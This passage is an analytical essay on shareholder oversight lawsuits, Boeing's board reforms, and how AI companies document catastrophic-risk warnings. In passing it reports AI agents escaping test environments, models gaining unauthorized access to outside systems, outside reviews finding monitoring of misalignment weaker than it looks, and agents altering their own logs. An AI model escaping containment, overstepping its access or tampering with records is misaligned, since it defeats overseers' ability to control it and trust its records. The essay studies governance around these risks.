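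But fear of lawsuits may not explain the whole increase. Companies with many scattered investors changed the most, and Bourveau and colleagues suggest that these investors demanded more information because they could no longer rely on suing. The forecast data begin in 1998, so the forecast result depends on the last five states to change their laws.

Boone, Fich and Griffin (2023), in *Shareholder litigation risk and the information environment*, also found more frequent disclosure after the state laws, but the gap between well-informed and poorly informed investors widened. They think the laws' effect on how managers ran their companies mattered more than any new willingness to talk. They found that disclosure became less frequent after a court ruling made securities class actions harder to bring. Schantl and Wagenhofer, reviewing studies on both sides, call the effect of litigation risk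 on disclosure "a contentious issue".

Earnings forecasts also differ from warnings of catastrophe in scope and timing. A forecast covers one company's next few months, and events soon prove it right or wrong, while a warning about human extinction usually covers a whole industry and has no deadline. Investors may sue a manager whose profit forecast was too high, but it is hard to imagine anyone suing a chief executive because a predicted catastrophe did not happen.

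The forecast studies are therefore of little help in predicting whether Amodei will keep giving odds. They are more relevant to narrower statements that could soon turn out wrong, such as a promise that agents will not escape from tests again. They also give a reason to track how warnings are worded as well as how many there are, since an executive could easily replace "25%" with "a serious risk".

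### Juries and companies that study a risk

In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), Viscusi tested whether people punish a company for having analyzed a danger before accepting it. Almost 500 jury-eligible adults considered a case about a car accident. In some versions, the carmaker had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save and decided not to make the improvement. The mock jurors imposed larger punishments when the carmaker had done this analysis, even if it was sound and of the kind government regulators use.

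A company that valued a human life at $7 million could expect a bigger penalty from the mock jurors than one that valued it at $1 million, even though the first company had given safety more weight. The jurors wanted to send the company a message, and they thought the award had to exceed the figure in its own analysis to do so. Further experiments, which Viscusi (2002) describes in *Punitive Damages*, showed that the awards also depended on how the company presented its analysis at trial.

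Real juries have reasoned similarly. In *Moseley v. General Motors*, a case about a fuel tank fire, jurors told interviewers that GM must have known of the risk because it had studied it. They awarded $101 million in punitive damages, the last million as an "exclamation point". In 1997 a jury ordered Chrysler to pay $250 million after a boy died in a minivan with an allegedly faulty door latch, which would have cost 50 cents per vehicle to replace, plus $100,000 for tooling. Companies often don't pay what a jury first awards, and appeals courts later threw out both of these awards.

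In a published reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepted the experiments' basic finding but argued that simulations can show only that a bias exists, not how large it would be in a real trial. He also doubted that the mock jurors were simply making a mistake, since they may have objected on moral grounds to putting a price on lives. In *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, Vidmar accused the wider research program on punitive damages of "overreaching".

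A judge decides a Delaware oversight suit without a jury, and Viscusi found in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that state judges made fewer errors in judging risk than mock jurors, though MacCoun doubts that judges do much better. More importantly, Delaware law treats a record of directors weighing a risk as a sign of good faith. The danger to a company comes from other lawsuits over the same accident.

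Suppose that in the pathogen case the board had read a memo estimating the chance that the model would help an attacker, considered spending $50 million on extra testing, and decided against it. The directors would offer the memo in Delaware as proof that they did their job, but the plaintiffs' lawyer in the families' lawsuit would read it to the jury. Careful wording would not make the memo safe in both cases. A lawyer who worries mostly about the families' lawsuit might advise the company not to write the memo, which would leave the directors with less protection and less information.

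### The AI companies since the lawsuits

AI executives have kept issuing public warnings while plaintiffs quote them in court. In September 2026, three months after Florida sued, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* described the executives as "increasingly" asserting that their technology could threaten humanity. On the day the four nonprofits sued, Swenson (2026) wrote in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that chief executives of major AI companies "haven't held back" about the risks. A week later, as Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei told CNBC that AI progress was like suddenly being able to drive at 200 miles per hour instead of 60, and suggested driving at only 90.

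The public warnings are weak evidence that the lawsuits have had no chilling effect. Executives who decide not to give interviews leave nothing to quote, so the visible warnings come from the people least worried about legal risk. The lawsuits are also recent, and none seeks damages from directors for a failure of oversight. The shareholder who sued Alphabet's board did not use the extinction warnings. Executives may not stop giving warnings until one of their colleagues has to pay damages.

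Leaders who have been warning of catastrophe for years would also gain little by stopping, because plaintiffs can still quote the old interviews and a sudden silence would look strange. Starting to issue warnings is a greater legal risk for a newly appointed chief executive with no such record. This autumn's warnings were part of a campaign for regulation, so the speakers had an unusually strong reason to make them publicly.

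Amodei's driving comparison gives no odds, unlike his 25% estimate of September 2025, and it presents Anthropic as the careful driver. This is only one interview, and he may have just liked the image. But the research on earnings forecasts gives a reason to look for this kind of change. Researchers could test for it by counting how often the same executives gave probabilities in interviews before and after June 2026, and comparing the counts with those for AI leaders whose companies had not been sued.

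Anthropic's registration statement is similarly mixed. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* counted more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, went through the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He complains that existential risk appears "briefly only in the passive voice" and that the company plays down the danger. These descriptions can both be true, since a company selling shares has good reason to list every risk but little reason to dwell on the worst one. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company, which has more to do with pleasing investors than with fear of oversight suits.

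The strongest sign of guardedness so far is OpenAI's alleged response to California's subpoenas. The California Attorney General alleges that the state received only blog posts and other public material, plus redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms. If so, the state got no internal reports, the documents that would show what employees had told managers.

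OpenAI disputes that it hides information. Smalley quotes the company as saying that it has published a detailed technical report on the Hugging Face breach, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the organizations affected. OpenAI also told the state about the more than 80 losses of control. Any company under investigation has ordinary reasons to hand over as little as it can, and a judge has yet to decide whether OpenAI handed over too little.

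Even so, the alleged behavior fits the legal incentives well. OpenAI's general warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks have caused it little legal trouble. Detailed accounts of its own accidents are far more useful than these warnings, both to plaintiffs and to people trying to prevent further accidents.

### Why silence is not safe

GM's caution about wording did not keep its documents private. Outsiders even read the training slides, which were marked confidential and ended with advice to consider how outsiders would interpret documents, according to CNN Money's *"Deathtrap," "widowmaker," "rolling sarcophagus"* (2014). The *Los Angeles Times*' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws* reports that Valukas's team went through more than 41 million documents and conducted over 350 interviews. Employees who take no notes can still testify, and a missing record can make people suspect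 that it is missing on purpose. Redaction can also backfire, as it did for Regions Bank's directors when their law firm's memorandum was redacted.

Saying nothing in public is usually lawful. No general rule requires a chief executive to publish a risk estimate, and in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) the US Supreme Court held that pure silence cannot support a claim under the main federal rule against misleading investors, although a half-truth can. An executive who stops warning about escaping agents but keeps praising the company's secure test environment moves from candor to something closer to deception. SB 53 separately bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California is already using OpenAI's reassurances against it. Dropping the reassurances along with the warnings would be the least risky way to say less, but few companies with a product to sell would want to do that.

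If executives keep bad news from the directors, they weaken a red-flag claim, but plaintiffs can then argue, as at Teligent, that the board had no reporting system. Euphemisms in board reports carry some of the same risk. A board that reads only about "unexpected agent behavior" might persuade a judge that it missed the danger, but the judge might then ask why its reports were so uninformative.

### A safe harbor for risk estimates

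Legislators could try to protect candor with a safe harbor, a rule that shields people from liability if they meet certain conditions. The simplest version would bar plaintiffs from using an executive's honest public estimate of catastrophic risk to prove what the company or its directors knew. Plaintiffs would usually lose little, since these estimates prove little. The rule might also reassure outside directors who would otherwise ask the chief executive to keep quiet.

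Since 1995, federal law has protected some forecasts from investors' lawsuits if they come with meaningful cautions, but the companies that Rogers and Van Buskirk studied still cut back their disclosures. Billings and colleagues note that the protection depends on context, so managers cannot be sure in advance that they have it. A safe harbor for "good-faith" risk estimates would have the same problem. Plaintiffs would ask for the executive's emails to show that the estimate was insincere, even though the safe harbor was meant to prevent that kind of search through private records.

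Protecting public estimates could also do harm, even if the rule worked. As in the hospital example, the estimates are most useful to shareholders when a board has no system for hearing about safety, so a safe harbor would remove evidence in the cases of worst neglect. It might also make warnings less believable. People already suspect AI executives of using talk of doom as marketing, and they would have more reason to if executives could never be held to their predictions.

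Viscusi has proposed protecting a company's internal analysis instead. A company would compare the cost of a safety measure with the value of the lives it would save, at the government's figure of roughly $9 million per death prevented. Plaintiffs could not show the analysis to a jury if the measure cost more than it was worth, but the analysis would have no protection if the company refused a measure that was worth its cost. GM would have failed this test easily. Fixing the switches would have cost about $100 million by the company's own assumption, while preventing the 124 deaths later attributed to them was worth more than $1.1 billion.

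The arithmetic doesn't work for extinction. With eight billion people alive, a precaution that cut the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million would save 80 lives on average, worth over $700 million. Anyone who takes the risk seriously would find that almost every precaution passes the test, and a company that turned any of them down would lose its protection. Nobody can measure such a small change in the odds, so a company could also get whatever answer it wanted by choosing its estimate.

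Viscusi's idea could work better for narrower dangers, such as agents escaping from a particular test, where engineers can count past incidents and estimate the cost of a repair. Legislators could protect a written analysis only if the company followed its recommendations and an outside evaluator had checked the figures. This rule would address silence in the company's own records, which does the most harm, without excusing a board that read the analysis and did nothing. Its weakness is that the company would probably be paying the evaluator.

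## Whether it leads companies to build and document oversight

Directors who fear an oversight suit can set up a safety committee, demand regular reports and keep minutes of what they asked. This is more useful than asking their chief executive to keep quiet, because the claim fails if the board made a sincere effort at oversight. Boeing's directors started taking all three steps in 2019, after two fatal crashes. They failed to get an oversight suit over the crashes dismissed, but they did get a later suit over the door plug dismissed. This sequence is the best evidence of how the threat of liability can change what boards do.

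### Boeing's first oversight suit

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, and another crashed in Ethiopia the following March. Both times, new flight software forced the plane's nose down. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, let the shareholders' claim against the directors proceed, both because the board had no system for overseeing aircraft safety and because it had ignored the first crash.

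None of the five standing committees on Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety. When the directors approved the 737 MAX in 2011, nobody asked whether larger engines would affect safety, according to three people who were there. Employees' safety complaints went to middle managers, who had no channel for reporting them to the board. After the first crash, the aviation regulator estimated that the existing fleet would have a fatal accident every two to three years unless Boeing changed the software. Boeing reached the same conclusion in its own analysis, but managers told the directors that the plane was safe. The board held its first call about the crash 25 days afterward, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 the directors resolved to delay their investigation, and less than a month later a second plane crashed.

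Shareholders rarely have direct proof that directors knew they were neglecting their duty, but in the Boeing case they did. Five days after the second crash, director Arthur Collins emailed David Calhoun, the lead director, proposing a full board meeting on quality. In a later email he recalled that at Medtronic, where both men had been directors, every board meeting began with product safety. Calhoun then told newspapers that Boeing's board had met "very, very quickly" after the first crash and had considered grounding the planes. According to the complaint, neither statement was true. Zurn took the interviews as evidence that Calhoun, at least, had known all along what the board should have been doing.

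Calhoun's interviews helped the shareholders because he described how a diligent board oversees a company, which showed that he knew the standard his own board had failed to meet. If an AI chief executive tells a journalist that the directors review every safety test, but the minutes contain no such reviews, that statement could be better evidence than a warning that AI might kill everyone.

### The settlement and the second suit

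The parties settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million. Insurers paid this to Boeing, minus up to $29.7 million for the shareholders' lawyers, according to Carrier Management (2021). OPB's *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* (2021) reports that no director had to pay anything. The directors admitted no wrongdoing. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represented the shareholders, calls it the largest cash settlement of an oversight claim in a Delaware court. The settlement was a little over 1% of the $20 billion that Boeing estimated in 2020 it had lost, excluding legal costs.

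The settlement also required Boeing to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to keep the jobs of chief executive and board chair separate. Its chief safety officer and chief compliance officer had to report to the board's Aerospace Safety Committee. For five years, an ombudsperson would hear concerns from employees who certify aircraft on the regulator's behalf.

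But the safety committee predates the settlement. Zurn's 2026 opinion lists the committee among the settlement's reforms, but her 2021 opinion dates it to August 26, 2019, almost three months before the first shareholder complaint. Two crashes, a grounded fleet and a criminal investigation are enough to explain why a board would want a safety committee, though the directors may well have expected a lawsuit too, since the Delaware Supreme Court had decided *Marchand* two months before they formed it. The settlement's main contribution was to make reporting to the committee mandatory, so that later directors could not easily let it lapse.

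By January 2024, when the door plug blew off, managers were supposed to tell the board or the committee about serious incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable. The committee met within a day of the accident and twice more the following week, and it arranged a factory inspection. After the 2018 crash, the chief executive had taken a week to send the directors a half-page email.

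These records were very useful to the directors in the second suit. The shareholders did not argue that the board lacked a reporting system. When they attacked the company's production targets as unsafe, Zurn pointed to a December 2022 presentation that rated staffing and quality as risks and noted that managers had already pushed the targets back by months.

The new system worked as a legal defense, but its effect on safety is harder to judge. A single accident is weak evidence that the system failed, because nobody can count any accidents it prevented. The door plug failure also hurt far fewer people than the crashes, though partly because the seats beside the panel happened to be empty. However, federal investigators attributed the missing bolts to "systemic nonconformance issues". Boeing had fixed the flow of information to its board, and the directors had been reading about inexperienced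 workers and poor recordkeeping for about two years. But both problems persisted in the factory and contributed to the accident.

### Building records instead of safety

Boeing's experience supports a common worry about oversight liability, that companies will produce records instead of improving safety. After the 2021 ruling, lawyers at Weil Gotshal advised boards to oversee product safety and said it was "perhaps even more important for litigation purposes" to document that oversight in a form the company could give to shareholders (*Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021).

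This is sound legal advice. Boeing gave the shareholders more than 44,100 documents before they filed their complaint, and Zurn wrote that if none of those documents helped clear the directors, she could reasonably infer that no such evidence existed. Undocumented oversight therefore does very little to help directors on a motion to dismiss. But keeping minutes costs much less than employing safety engineers, so a cynical board could get a good deal of legal protection without making anyone safer.

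The temptation to polish minutes has probably grown since 2025, when Delaware limited most shareholders to requesting formal board materials. Shareholders would now find it much harder to get an email like Collins's before suing, and a company gains more from polished minutes when a case depends on them.

Delaware judges sometimes let an oversight claim go ahead even when the company has formal oversight structures. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), the Delaware Court of Chancery did so in a case about Kandi Technologies, a Delaware corporation based in China that sold parts for electric vehicles. Kandi had an audit committee, a finance chief, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and a written ethics code. Compliance Podcast Network's *Expanding Compliance Obligations of the Board* quotes the court as calling these the "trappings of oversight".

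In March 2016, Kandi's audit committee met for the first time in a year and spent thirty minutes on the annual results and the company's dealings with related businesses. Eight days after Kandi filed its annual report, the committee approved, without meeting, $42 million of transactions with one of those businesses, which managers had described very differently at the meeting. The judge saw "no possible way" that the committee could have done everything its charter required in half an hour. Kandi later had to restate almost three years of results. According to Skadden (2020), the judge noted that Kandi could have produced documents showing real oversight, if any existed, and called their absence "telling".

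*Hughes* makes the yearly safety briefing in the pathogen case look a little less secure, especially if the board's own charter promised more. But *Hughes* was an easy case. *Three Is Not A Trend* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) argues that Kandi's audit committee behaved nothing like the vast majority of others. A committee that met for three hours every month and approved whatever managers proposed would be much harder to expose, because its records would look like Boeing's.

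Research on compliance programs gives some reason for pessimism. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued that US law rewards companies for having such programs despite little evidence that they reduce misconduct, and that many exist only for show. *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (2002), by McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, found that ethics codes and training did not reduce violations of workplace safety law. That result is hard to interpret, because companies with more violations have more reason to adopt a program.

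A later study found more encouraging results under some conditions. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel examined US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised to police themselves. Those that had promised were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of penalties. Facilities with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through.

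That evidence suggests that an oversight settlement is unlikely to reform a company, because a company with a poor record makes the promises under threat. AI companies adopted their first safety policies voluntarily, which is more promising. But the other condition that helped was close surveillance, and regulators have only recently begun to watch AI companies.

### What the AI companies have built

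The main AI companies now have many of the things that Boeing lacked in 2018. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The frameworks describe dangerous capabilities that a model might develop, such as helping to make biological weapons, and the safeguards the company intends to have in place by the time a model develops them.

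OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee with the power to stop a release. When the company restructured in October 2025, the committee stayed with the nonprofit foundation, not the operating company in which investors hold shares. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could attend the operating company's board meetings but was not one of its directors. Most directors sat on both boards, so this arrangement may make little difference to safety. But in an oversight suit, a court would ask what the operating company's directors knew, and the company's lawyers would want minutes showing that they received the committee's findings as directors of the operating company.

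Anthropic's risk reports are the most detailed of these documents. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than sixty pages on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It lists ways the analysis could be wrong, including that the models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment, and the report includes that review. A director could get much better questions from this report than from interviews about the odds of catastrophe.

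METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

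The review was fairly but not completely independent. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or blocked its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next review. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. This time Anthropic used its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers.

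A critical outside review is stronger evidence against a board than an executive's risk estimate because it is about one company's models and safeguards, and it gives the directors an obvious reason to ask what is wrong with their monitoring. The October review would help Anthropic's directors in court if they read it and pressed managers for an answer. If they read it and did nothing, it would be much closer to a red flag than Amodei's 25% estimate, though shareholders would still need to connect the weak monitoring to the harm that followed.

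Preparing material for outside review has also led at least one company to find an incident that its own search had missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling material for METR discovered transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

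A lawyer and a forecaster can reach very different judgments about the delay Amodei announced in his November 30 essay. Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, until January, but is continuing smaller-scale research. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

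The delay would help the directors in court regardless of its effect on the timeline. The forecast doesn't measure everything that matters. Anthropic said it wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of that work could help a lot, but a judge would have no practical way to find out whether it did. The essay also contains little about the board, so the directors would need records of their own part in the decision.

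A written policy helps directors only if the company follows it. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept running tests despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. If this is true, the policies help prove the state's case. The judge in *Hughes* similarly used the audit committee's charter to show how little the committee had done. Under SB 53, a large developer that violates its published framework also violates the law.

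Precise promises are easier to break than vague ones, so a cautious lawyer may prefer a framework that commits the company to "appropriate safeguards" over one that requires a test to stop when an agent escapes. The vaguer version would be much less useful to the engineers running the test.

### How much oversight liability explains

The timing suggests that oversight liability did little to bring about the safety frameworks. The first ones appeared in 2023, before any law required them, and no Delaware court has yet ruled on a board's oversight of AI. The companies had other reasons to write them, including to influence regulation, reassure worried employees and show that they took their own warnings seriously.

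Since then, many others, including California and the European Union, have started asking for the same records. Stanford Law School notes that the voluntary US standards call for model inventories, monitoring and incident response plans. Large business customers often ask for security documentation before signing a contract. The companies would still have to produce most of this paperwork if Delaware abolished oversight claims.

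Insurers pay when directors settle, so they could in principle do much of the monitoring expected of shareholders. They can ask about safety oversight before they sell a policy and charge careless boards more. But Baker and Griffith's *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007), which drew on interviews with people in the industry, found that insurers did very little to monitor the companies they covered. Insurance also weakens the threat of a lawsuit. Boeing's directors paid nothing toward one of the largest settlements of its kind, and the penalty for an outside director is usually embarrassment and several years of litigation.

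The clearest effects of oversight liability come from settlements. Alphabet, which develops frontier AI, settled a shareholder suit over antitrust compliance in 2025. It agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and to set up a separate board committee for risk and compliance. But nothing guarantees that a committee created to settle an antitrust suit will spend much time on catastrophic risk.

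Oversight liability probably matters most for getting safety information past management to the board. Most of the other demands fall on the company, and managers can meet many of them without involving an outside director. California's quarterly reports of employees' concerns do go to directors, but directors may not read them. An oversight suit concerns what each director knew and did, which gives the board's lawyers a reason to put safety on the agenda and directors a reason to ask questions. The effect would be modest, and nobody has measured it for AI companies. Researchers could start by checking whether boards in states that made derivative suits harder to bring were slower to create risk committees.

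### What the record should contain

If a chief executive publicly puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, the board's records should show who received the warning, what they asked, what they decided and what happened next. The entries below are invented.

| Question | Useful entry | Nearly useless entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the warning? | All nine directors read the interview and a memo from the safety team on March 3 | The board received a safety update |
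| What did they ask? | Which of our models could cause this, how would we find out, and who disagrees with the estimate? | A discussion followed |
| What did they decide? | Stop one kind of test until engineers fix the network controls; continue the others, for stated reasons | The board noted the report |
| What happened next? | The head of security had until April 15; an outside team tested the fix on April 20 and it failed; the pause continues | Management will keep monitoring the situation |

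A record that covers only the first question is worse for the directors than no record of the interview. It proves that the warning reached them, which shareholders often fail to show, and suggests that they did nothing about it. But a board that never discusses the interview, as a lawyer might therefore recommend, loses its best evidence of good faith and could look like Blue Bell's.

Directors don't have to agree with the chief executive. They might conclude that 20% is far too high, or that the danger comes mainly from other companies. If they write down their reasons and still ask what could go wrong with their own models, they have engaged with the warning. The minutes should also include dissent. A record that one director wanted to stop all the tests and was outvoted is good evidence that the board took the question seriously, even though a plaintiff would certainly quote the objection.

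The last question in the table is the easiest to neglect and the most useful for safety. Compliance Podcast Network's *Boeing, Caremark, and the Evidence of Good-Faith Oversight* recommends that boards track each repair until someone has tested that it works, and that they escalate persistent problems instead of relabeling them. Boeing's stamping figures did not improve despite the extra training, and Zurn did not hold that against the directors. A more demanding board would have set a deadline for the figures to improve and decided in advance what to do if they didn't.

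Board records also depend on what engineers keep. Stanford Law School warns that AI systems that modify themselves can overwrite the history linking a result to a decision and a responsible person. If a company lets its agents alter their own logs, managers may be unable to reconstruct how an agent escaped, and even the most conscientious directors would have no reliable record to review. A director can quickly ask whether the logs are tamper-proof, and the answer is worth recording in the board's minutes.
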